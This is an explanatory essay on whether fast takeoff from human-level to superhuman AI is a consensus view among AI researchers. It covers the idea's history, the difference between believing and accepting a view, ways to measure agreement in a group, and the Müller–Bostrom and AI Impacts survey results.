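# Is fast takeoff from human-level to superhuman AI a consensus view among AI researchers?

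## What fast takeoff and consensus mean

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. Fast takeoff is the claim that this transition would take about two years or less. In a slow takeoff, it would take many years or decades. The difference matters for safety because a shorter transition gives people less time to study the new systems, correct mistakes and agree on rules. Whether AI researchers believe a fast takeoff would happen is a separate question from whether it would, and the answer depends on how several loosely used terms are defined.

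Human-level AI is AI that can do about everything a skilled person can do, but surveys need a more precise definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) polled 2,778 researchers and defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A system that writes software better than any engineer but cannot wire a house falls short of this standard, so machines that meet it will probably have surpassed people at many tasks some time before.

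Superhuman AI is AI vastly better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Many authors call it superintelligence. Many also use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-level AI, though some define it more strictly than others. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. Such a loop is one possible cause of fast takeoff, but it could also run for twenty years before producing anything superhuman. A developer who suddenly bought far more hardware might also make a system much more capable without such a loop.

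### The idea from 1962 to 2018

The British statistician I. J. Good described most of the idea of fast takeoff in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine about its own construction and ask it to design a better one. Good expected "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before, and guessed that it would come in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

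Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not say how long this would take. The word "explosion" suggests speed, but the argument works equally well if the gap opens in a week or in thirty years.

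Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more specific about speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He had little doubt that once people could build a machine equal to themselves, they could build better ones "shortly thereafter". He thought the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after it began.

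In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over fast takeoff in what became known as the Foom debate. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to improve itself could quickly surpass everyone else. Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, he repeated this objection in his review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that introduced the terms used in the dispute.

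That book was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked how long it would take to go from a human-level machine, if one is developed, to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. His reasons were that AI would come to do most of the work of improving AI, and that further improvement might well become easier. *Superintelligence 6* calls this argument one of the most controversial in the book and disagrees with it.

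"Fast takeoff" has never had a settled definition. Bostrom's scale calls a two-year takeoff "moderate", and the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, likewise reserves "fast" for roughly days or hours. A two-year limit includes all of Bostrom's fast takeoffs and many of his moderate ones, so someone who rejects the idea of an overnight takeoff may still accept a two-year one.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measure that doesn't require defining intelligence. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. AI Impacts also looked for historical precedents, in which output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times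 as long, and found them only before 3,000 BC.

Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes total output from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to 100% of human output. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this had already doubled the economy. The example narrowly counts as slow takeoff, even though AI output overtakes that of the entire human workforce within a few years.

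Whether a takeoff counts as fast depends just as much on when the measurement starts. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. For a similar period, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson forecast about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs to AI that can do all of them, then at most one more year to significantly superhuman AI. The total is up to about four years from the 20% mark, but only the last year or less comes after human-level AI. Measured from human-level AI, Davidson's forecast is therefore a fast takeoff, although some people had earlier called this kind of scenario slow. Unsurprisingly, *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the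 concepts that AI safety researchers should rely on less.

### Five claims that people run together

An argument for fast takeoff usually travels with several other claims, and a reader who nods at one of them can easily seem to have agreed to the rest:

1. Human-level AI is possible.
2. Human-level AI is near, for instance within ten or twenty years.
3. AI will automate AI research, meaning the research and engineering that produce better AI.
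4. This automation will speed up AI progress.
5. The speed-up will carry AI from human-level to superhuman within about two years.

Only the last of these is fast takeoff. Agreement tends to decrease further down the list. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers' predictions converged on AI moving from assistant to autonomous developer of AI, but diverged after that point.

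AI could automate research without speeding it up much. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI hold roughly this view. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra describes them as expecting automated research to go modestly faster, or thinking that science will need the automation just to keep up its old pace. They can accept that AI will do the research and still expect no takeoff.

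Accelerating progress need not produce superhuman AI within two years of human-level AI, either. In an example based on Cotra's sketch of a "slow" takeoff, a researcher expects AI to take over all the intellectual work of science in mid-2028. She thinks human-level AI is possible and near, and she expects AI to do AI research and to improve AI at a rising rate. But she thinks this feedback loop cannot get going on software alone. Machines must also automate the physical side, from the chip factories to the equipment inside them, and building all that takes time. If she expects the move from human-level to superhuman AI to take six years, she accepts the first four claims but rejects fast takeoff. Even on the slow view, Cotra notes, the world would become unrecognisable within a matter of years.

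People who expect a fast takeoff think better software alone can drive the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In their view, fully automated AI research would produce unfathomably superhuman AI within months, before physical technology had changed much.

Grace and colleagues asked about the last two claims separately. In one question, they presented the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. In another, they asked for the probability that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. A respondent can consistently call the argument likely and give the two-year outcome a low probability, because the tenfold speed-up might arrive in the fourth year, and because faster technological progress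 is different from superhuman AI.

Someone can also think each step in the chain is likely and still be unsure that all of them will happen. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will automate AI research, an 80% chance that this would speed up progress, and an 80% chance that the speed-up would lead to superhuman AI within two years. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

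### Speed after arrival

Fast takeoff is the claim that if human-level AI arrives, superhuman AI will follow within about two years. AI researchers call a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive a timeline, and someone's timeline doesn't determine whether they expect fast takeoff. For example, someone who expects human-level AI next year may think that superhuman AI will take another half-century.

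Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge quotes his separate prediction that such a machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. The timing forecast failed, but that is no evidence on whether such a machine would set off an explosion, because none was built.

Forecasters now report timelines and takeoff speeds separately. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists them as distinct quantities to revise as evidence comes in. A combined forecast needs both. Someone who gives a 50% chance to human-level AI by 2030, and a 20% chance to a two-year transition from there to superhuman AI if it arrives by then, gives only a 10% chance to both happening. News reports of "short timelines" usually include only the first probability.

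When takeoff starts and how fast it goes are distinct but related questions, and people disagree about how they are related. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, suggests that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues nearly the opposite, that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because only a handful of leading laboratories exist today and they could coordinate more easily than a larger number later. The definition of AGI also affects both estimates. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, tend to have a milder version of AGI in mind. A milder definition makes the arrival date earlier and the time from then to superhuman AI longer, so two people who expect the same future can report different dates and takeoff speeds.

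### Consensus among whom, and on what

The statement "there is a consensus among AI researchers" is incomplete until the speaker specifies which researchers, what claim they agree on, and the level of agreement.

The answer can depend on which AI researchers are asked. Grace and colleagues invited people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, most of whom don't work on anything related to takeoff. Field and colleagues sought out people who had written about self-improving AI, attended workshops on related subjects, or been recommended as having thought hard about it. Even within this smaller group, academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

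Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, though the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Answers about an "intelligence explosion" therefore shouldn't be treated as answers about superhuman AI within two years.

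A consensus is a view that nearly all members of a group hold, with little informed dissent. A view that most members hold is a dominant view, which is much weaker than a consensus. Holding a view means thinking it true, or at least clearly more likely than not. Many people who don't hold a view still take it seriously, meaning they give it enough credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) to study it or prepare for it.

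Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano, for example, as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. A group of researchers who all gave it those odds might unanimously support preparing for fast takeoff even though none of them believed it was coming. Distinguishing researchers who hold the view from those who only take it seriously requires explicit tests and a claim specific enough to test. One such claim is that nearly all authors at the leading AI conferences think it more likely than not that superhuman AI would follow HLMI within two years.

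## How to tell whether a view is held or only taken seriously

Scientists often spend years on theories they think are probably false. To explain how this can be reasonable, philosophers of science have distinguished believing a claim from activities that look much like believing it, such as working on it, arguing for it and planning around it. AI researchers can do all of these with fast takeoff without believing it will happen, so anyone counting how many believe it needs the same distinctions.

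### Belief and what resembles it

Willingness to act on a view shows that someone takes it seriously, but not that they hold it. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James called a hypothesis live if it strikes a particular person as a real possibility, and he measured liveness by that person's willingness to act. A chemist who finds a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it, he wrote, believes in it "to that extent". By this measure, anyone who prepares for a fast takeoff believes in it a little. They may still not expect one, just as a homeowner who buys fire insurance doesn't expect her house to burn down.

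In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. According to Nyrup, whose Durham thesis traces the history of the idea, Laudan was answering critics who thought science irrational because scientists sometimes take up theories with clearly less evidence than their rivals. Laudan replied that these scientists pursue the theories without accepting them. He thought scientists should accept the theory with the greatest overall success at solving problems, but pursue the line of research that is now succeeding fastest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*. Suppose an old theory has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved ten and solves five more each year. A scientist who follows Laudan will accept the old theory and work on the new one. Nearly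 all philosophers of science now accept some such distinction, though not necessarily Laudan's criteria.

Whether a claim is worth pursuing also depends on people's goals. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that pursuing something is rational for someone if and only if it serves a given set of goals. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, one of their examples, needs a workable method, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh the dangers, but it doesn't require anyone to think that aliens will probably be found. The number of people working on fast takeoff is likewise poor evidence of how many expect it.

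The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used "acceptance" differently from Laudan. In his definitions, quoted in Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel it true when one thinks about it. To accept a claim is to have a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) point out that people have direct control over acceptance in this sense, but mostly not over belief. If a research director tells her staff to plan as though a fast takeoff will happen, they can do so immediately, but she can't make them expect one.

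William Alston adopted much of Cohen's account but rejected his view that only acceptance involves using a claim as a premise. For Alston, reasoning from a claim is also part of believing it. A researcher who reasons from fast takeoff therefore shows only that she accepts it if Cohen was right, but also gives some evidence that she believes it if Alston was. That evidence can be weak, as Alston's own example shows. A defensive captain in American football judges that a run up the middle is the other side's most likely next play, and lines up the team to meet it. The captain doesn't firmly believe that this play is coming, because with five or six plays to choose from, the most likely one could have only a 30% chance.

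Will Fleisher described a further attitude, held by people who argue for theories they doubt. In *Rational Endorsement*, he gives the example of Ellie, an entomologist who studies the brightly coloured wings of a Madagascan moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie has more confidence in this theory than in a newer one, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. But few people are working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes flatly asserts it. Outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement, a lasting commitment to advocate a claim within a field of research for the good of the inquiry. Ellie's reasons for endorsing the theory need not be reasons to think it true. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher observes that the absence of other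 people working on a theory can be a reason both to pursue it and to doubt it.

Fleisher imagines a philosopher who declares a theory correct in a conference talk and then, over drinks, admits to being only about 40% confident in it. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson objected that such behaviour is spineless. Richard Jeffrey left even less room for endorsement. He wanted scientists to give society probabilities and not to favour any theory, according to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003). But Fleisher confines endorsement to research, and thinks that people who bet, build things or advise on public policy do best to follow their beliefs and credences. On either view, someone who wants advice on fast takeoff should ask researchers for a probability.

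### Five tests for one researcher

Suppose a researcher has written about the claim that superhuman AI would follow HLMI within two years, and someone wants to know whether she holds it.

One clue is whether a researcher writes "could" or "might", since someone who gives a claim a 2% chance can sincerely write that it could happen. A claim without a hedge isn't strong evidence of belief either, because researchers commonly assert their theories flatly despite good reasons for doubt, as Fleisher points out in *Endorsement and Assertion*. Fleisher distinguishes evidential assertions, such as reports of experimental results, from advocacy. A speaker expects her audience to believe evidential assertions on her word, but she expects them to argue with advocacy. A flat prediction of fast takeoff in a paper is usually advocacy. What a researcher says in private, when she has no position to defend,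 is better evidence of what she believes. If even then she will only say "might", she probably doesn't hold the view, unless she hedges everything.

The most direct test is to ask a researcher how likely she thinks fast takeoff is, assuming HLMI arrives. Fleisher treats it as a basic principle that nobody should believe a claim she thinks is more likely false than true, so a researcher who answers 30% can't rationally believe in fast takeoff. An answer of 60% is less clear. Alston was inclined to say that unqualified belief leaves no room for doubt, and that a person at 60% only believes the claim is more likely than not. Counting everyone above 50% as holding the view is therefore generous to fast takeoff, and a group that falls short of consensus on that count would also fall short on a stricter one.

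Surprise can separate firm believers from those who only lean towards the claim. Alston lists it among the signs of belief, since people tend to be surprised when they learn that something they believed is false. In information theory, an event to which someone gave probability *p* carries −log₂(*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. If AI is still not superhuman two years after HLMI arrives, that outcome carries about 3.3 bits for a researcher who had given fast takeoff 90%, and so had given this outcome only 10%. It carries about 1.2 bits for a researcher who had said 55%, barely more than the coin, and about 0.3 bits for one who had said 20%.

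Her plans are harder to interpret. She uses fast takeoff as a premise if her plans make sense only when it is true, for instance if she drops every project that would need more than two years after HLMI to produce results. If she only takes small precautions in case it happens, that shows only that she takes the view seriously, because precautions can be worthwhile at low probabilities when the possible loss is large. Even if she uses it as a premise, she may do so in only one context. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is also relevant. She might assume a two-year takeoff when designing an emergency procedure without believing in it, because a procedure quick enough for two years will also work for ten. If she believed in it, she would also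 assume it when advising students on their careers.

A bet gives a researcher a reason to be accurate. Suppose a colleague offers her even odds on fast takeoff, and they agree to cancel the bet if HLMI has not arrived by a certain date. If she cares only about the money, she should accept only if her credence is above 50%. But money may be of little use to her in a world with superhuman AI, so she might refuse even if she sincerely expects fast takeoff. Her colleague can reduce this problem by giving her $100 now. She keeps it if fast takeoff happens, returns it if HLMI misses the date, and pays him $200 if HLMI arrives but superhuman AI doesn't follow within two years. Ignoring interest, she still gains $100 if she is right and loses $100 if she is wrong, so the break-even credence is still 50%, but she can spend the money before takeoff. Her colleague has to trust her to pay if she loses,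 possibly decades later.

These tests will sometimes conflict. A researcher might argue for fast takeoff in every paper and build her research on it, yet put its probability at 35% when a friend asks. Like Ellie, she endorses the claim without holding it. Another might say 70% but turn down every bet and save for a pension as usual. Alston allowed that people can feel sure of something and still rarely act on it, and thought that in such cases we should qualify the claim that they believe it. To judge what researchers expect, we should give more weight to a private credence than to published advocacy, and more still to a credence that a researcher will bet on.

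### Measures for a group

When a survey collects credences from hundreds of people, an analyst has to summarize them in a few numbers. The share of respondents above 50% measures how many hold the view, and the share at 10% or more measures how many at least take it seriously. The median is the middle credence when the answers are in order. The spread, such as the standard deviation, measures how much respondents differ. Reporting only the mean can hide all of this information.

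Three hypothetical groups each have 100 researchers. In group A, everyone gives fast takeoff a 20% chance. In group B, 20 people are certain it will happen and 80 are certain it won't. In group C, 10 people say 90%, 40 say 20% and 50 say 6%.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean credence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share above 50% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Share at 10% or more | 100% | 20% | 50% |
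| Median credence | 20% | 0% | 13% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 0 | 40 | 24 |

Members of all three groups give fast takeoff a 20% chance on average, so reporting that average would be accurate but wouldn't show how many of them hold the view. In A, everybody takes it seriously but nobody holds it. In B, a fifth of the members hold it and the rest dismiss it entirely. In C, a few members hold it, many take it seriously without holding it, and half give it little credence.

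Other single numbers can mislead too, and only the full set of answers avoids the problem. The median in C is 13%, the midpoint of the two middle answers, 6% and 20%, but nobody in the group gave a figure near it. Surveyors often describe spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. That range is zero in A, where everyone agrees, and also in B, where a fifth of the group contradicts the rest.

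A mean or median credence alone can sometimes show roughly how much of a group holds a view. A mean of 25% or less shows that fewer than half do, because if half gave credences above 50%, the mean would be above 25% even if everyone else were at zero. A median below 50% shows that at most half do. A mean of 95% or more shows that at least 90% do, because if more than a tenth were at 50% or below, the mean would be under 95% even if everyone else were certain. A median can't show that nearly everyone holds the view, however high it is, because the most sceptical members have little effect on it.

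### A graded scale

The following scale has five categories, based on the share of a group's members who hold a view and the share who give it at least a 10% chance. "Consensus" and "no consensus" alone are too few categories for groups this different.

| Grade | Credence above 50% | Credence of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least 90% of members | Follows from the first column |
| Dominant | More than 50%, but under 90% | Follows from the first column |
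| Divided | 20% to 50% | Any share |
| Widely taken seriously | Under 20% | At least a third |
| Fringe | Under 20% | Under a third |

The thresholds are partly conventional, but there are reasons for them. Consensus requires nearly all members to agree, and at 90% a random panel of ten would contain one dissenter on average. A threshold of 99% would be too strict for a survey, since a few respondents always misread the question or tick the wrong box. The 90% threshold should also apply to the members who know the subject best, because a consensus leaves little room for informed dissent. A dominant view requires a majority because that is what the word means.

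The 20% threshold for a divided group also comes from the panel of ten. If a fifth of a group holds a view, the panel has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one person who holds it, so most discussions of the subject in the field would include such a person. The one-third threshold for a view taken seriously has a rougher basis. If a journal sends a paper on the view to three reviewers, on average one of them would give the view at least a 10% chance of being true.

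The threshold is 10% because someone who says 3% may mean little more than that she can't rule the claim out, while someone who says 25% already treats it as a leading possibility. The choice of threshold can change the result. In group C, lowering it to 5% would raise the share who take fast takeoff seriously from 50% to 100%. Smaller probabilities may still justify precautions, but the reason would then be the size of the stakes rather than the state of opinion.

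The 50% line creates a similar problem. The scale grades a view as a consensus if 100 people all say 51%, but as only widely taken seriously if they all say 49%. An analyst should therefore repeat the count with the line at 60% and call the grade borderline if it changes.

On this scale, fast takeoff is widely taken seriously in groups A and C, while group B is just divided. The scale also applies to the opposite claim, that superhuman AI would not follow within two years. Everyone in A gives that claim an 80% probability, so A has a consensus against fast takeoff. C barely reaches one too, with 90 of its 100 members holding the claim, and the claim is dominant in B.

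### The climate comparison

Climate change is the best-known case of researchers trying to measure a scientific consensus. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes analysed the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus position that human activity had caused most of the recent warming, and none rejected it. The other quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

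John Cook and colleagues did a larger study, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). They rated 11,944 abstracts and found that 66.4% took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, 32.6% endorsed the claim, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. To check it, they asked scientists to rate their own papers. Only 35.5% of these papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the claim.

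Counting papers this way would give bad results for fast takeoff. Oreskes treated papers on the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, as implicit acceptance. That was reasonable, since few people would design a way to cut emissions if they doubted that emissions mattered. But a paper on how to prepare for a fast takeoff makes sense even if its author gives it a 10% chance. Silence is also harder to interpret. A climate scientist may not mention the human cause of warming because all her readers take it for granted, whereas someone who writes about image recognition doesn't mention takeoff because it is irrelevant to the paper. And when an author like Ellie does argue for a theory in print, the paper is evidence of endorsement, not belief, so someone has to ask AI researchers what they think about takeoff to find out.

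The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes counting scientists rather than papers. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he argues that a claim is safe from later revision if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* adds that these scientists must be willing to state it "without caveats or hedging", which is a strict form of the test for "could" and "might". *Second level evidence for future-proof science* explains that the evidence for such a claim can be so vast and specialised that no individual scientist could master all of it, so outsiders do better to look at how far the experts agree.

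Vickers also says that no claim meeting the standard has ever been overturned. This is hard to check because no one surveyed eighteenth-century chemists, and a defender can answer almost any counterexample by saying the community was not diverse enough. The standard is also too strict for a forecast. If every AI researcher gave fast takeoff an 85% chance, hardly any would call it an established fact, but it would be odd to deny that they had a consensus. The graded scale's 90% threshold, with credence above one half, suits predictions better.

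Vickers has since developed a survey method that is easier to adapt. In Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, local coordinators email scientists at their own institutions a link to a "10 second survey", which contains one statement and a five-point scale of agreement. Vickers and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists in June 2023. A survey on takeoff would have to ask for a probability instead of agreement, since someone who thinks fast takeoff is 55% likely and someone who thinks it is 95% likely might both tick "agree".

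A survey of researchers' views would also need a precise statement. Coda Story reports that an earlier trial about the greenness of grass drew many replies but almost worthless data. Some respondents argued that grass really has a colour, and others that only light exists physically and green is what a person perceives. A survey on whether "AI will take off fast" would have the same problem, since some people measure takeoff from HLMI and others from much weaker systems.

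### Agreement without independence

A sceptic might reply that even a well-measured consensus is no evidence unless its members reached it independently. James similarly thought that people held ordinary opinions mostly because those opinions had prestige: "Our faith is faith in some one else's faith". Many people who discuss takeoff have read the same few writers, including Good and Bostrom, and talk mainly to each other.

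Agreement among researchers can be much weaker evidence when they copy one another. Suppose each researcher is twice as likely to predict fast takeoff if it would really happen as if it would not. If ten researchers predict it independently, the odds of fast takeoff rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which turns a 50% chance into 99.9%. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double, and the 50% becomes 67%.

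Real groups fall between these extremes. When the errors in *n* people's estimates have an average correlation of *r*, the mean of their estimates is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With 1,000 researchers and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten independent people. Adding more researchers would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*. The objection is right that a large survey can contain much less evidence than its size suggests, but agreement without full independence still counts as evidence, since ten independent opinions are better than one.

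It also matters why researchers agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if each has checked the same data and looked for mistakes than if they took the view from a famous colleague. Discussion can help as well as harm. Fleisher cites psychological experiments in which groups that started out in disagreement and argued it through were better at finding the truth. This is one reason Vickers insists on a diverse community, since people with different training are less likely to share a blind spot.

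The objection concerns whether a consensus is a good guide to the truth, not whether one exists. If 95% of AI researchers had picked up a belief in fast takeoff from their friends, they would still hold it, and a survey that found a consensus would be correct. The same doubt applies to a majority that rejects fast takeoff. James thought that the intellectual climate could make hypotheses dead as well as live, and a researcher may dismiss fast takeoff only because the people around her do. Surveyors can look for such effects by asking respondents how much they had thought about the question beforehand and whether they can state the best argument against their own answer.

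## What large surveys of AI researchers have found since 2012

Two survey projects have asked AI researchers how likely superhuman AI would be within two years of human-level AI, assuming human-level AI arrives. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran the first in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts ran the second in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The assumption that human-level AI will arrive matters because many researchers once doubted it. In a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference, which Müller and Bostrom later published, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Someone who believes this has no view on how fast takeoff will be, but can still say how fast it would be if human-level AI did arrive.

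### The Müller–Bostrom survey

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to answer a short online questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and most of its members did no technical work. The second had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a research programme whose supporters wanted the field to aim directly at general AI. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

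The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. This is a much lower bar than in the AI Impacts surveys, where machines must beat human workers at every task. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that AI would "greatly surpass" what any person can do in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years of it. Respondents picked each probability from a menu in steps of one percentage point. The table gives the median answers.

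| Group | Answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts gave "a low probability for a fast takeoff" but a significant probability to superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. Every group they surveyed, even the enthusiasts for general AI, thought a fast takeoff unlikely. The 30-year result depends more on who is counted. The general-AI group supplied 42% of the answers and was far more confident than any other group that superintelligence would arrive in that time. The most-cited authors gave it even odds, so the paper's summary that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years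 after HLMI isn't accurate for them.

The overall figures roughly place fast takeoff on the graded scale. The median probability for a takeoff within two years was 10%, so at least half of the respondents gave it 10% or more, which rules out the fringe grade. The mean was 19%, which limits how many respondents can have held the view. If a share *p* of respondents gave 51% or more, and at least half gave 10% or more, the mean must be at least 51*p* + 10(0.5 − *p*), or 5 + 41*p*. With a mean of 19, *p* is at most about a third, so fast takeoff was either a view that divided the group or one that the group widely took seriously.

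The second is more likely. The answers had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. A gamma distribution (a common curve for lopsided data) with those values has a median very close to the real one and puts only about a tenth of respondents above 50%. This estimate uses only summary figures, and it is rough because people favour round numbers and real answers don't follow a smooth curve. But a view that about a tenth of respondents hold, and that half give at least a 10% chance, still easily counts as "widely taken seriously".

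Fast takeoff may have been a fringe view among the most-cited authors. Their median estimate was 5%, so at least 15 of the 29 gave it 5% or less. It would count as widely taken seriously only if at least ten of the other 14 gave it 10% or more, and the median doesn't show whether they did. With only 29 respondents, two or three different answers could change the grade.

The median probability that all respondents gave to superintelligence arriving within 30 years of HLMI was 75%, so more than half probably expected it in that time. But their answers had a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 35 points. If nine in ten respondents had answered above 50%, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 30 points, so the view was dominant but not a consensus. It is also compatible with a 30-year takeoff, which is fifteen times as long as a fast one.

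### The AI Impacts surveys

Müller and Bostrom surveyed small groups, two of which came from conferences they had organised. AI Impacts instead wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The 2022 survey ran from June to August and had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey ran for three weeks in October and had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited.

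AI Impacts deliberately said little about the subject in its survey invitation, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so a researcher with strong opinions on takeoff had no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also paid respondents, and tested the questions on people who explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

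AI Impacts asked most questions of only a random part of the sample so that it could fit more into the survey. As a result, only 281 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave a probability for superhuman AI within two years. Respondents didn't choose which questions they saw, and on average 96% of those shown an ordinary question answered it. Results from a random tenth of the sample are less precise than results from the whole sample, but no more biased.

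In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and 30 years after HLMI. In another, respondents estimated how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically over the same periods. Grace and colleagues call this speed-up explosive progress. The table shows the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

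| Outcome after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |

The first row comes closest to measuring belief in fast takeoff directly. In 2023, the median probability among the 281 respondents was 10%, so at least half gave it 10% or less and at least half gave it 10% or more. Fast takeoff was therefore not a consensus, dominant or fringe view among these researchers. The median alone can't show whether the view was "divided", which would require at least a fifth of respondents to give it more than 50%, or "widely taken seriously". If the answers were spread out roughly as they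 were in the Müller–Bostrom survey, about a tenth gave it more than 50%, and the view was widely taken seriously.

In each of the three surveys, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 90% probability that AI would *not* be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. Rejecting fast takeoff is therefore at least a dominant view. It might even be a consensus, though a median can't establish one.

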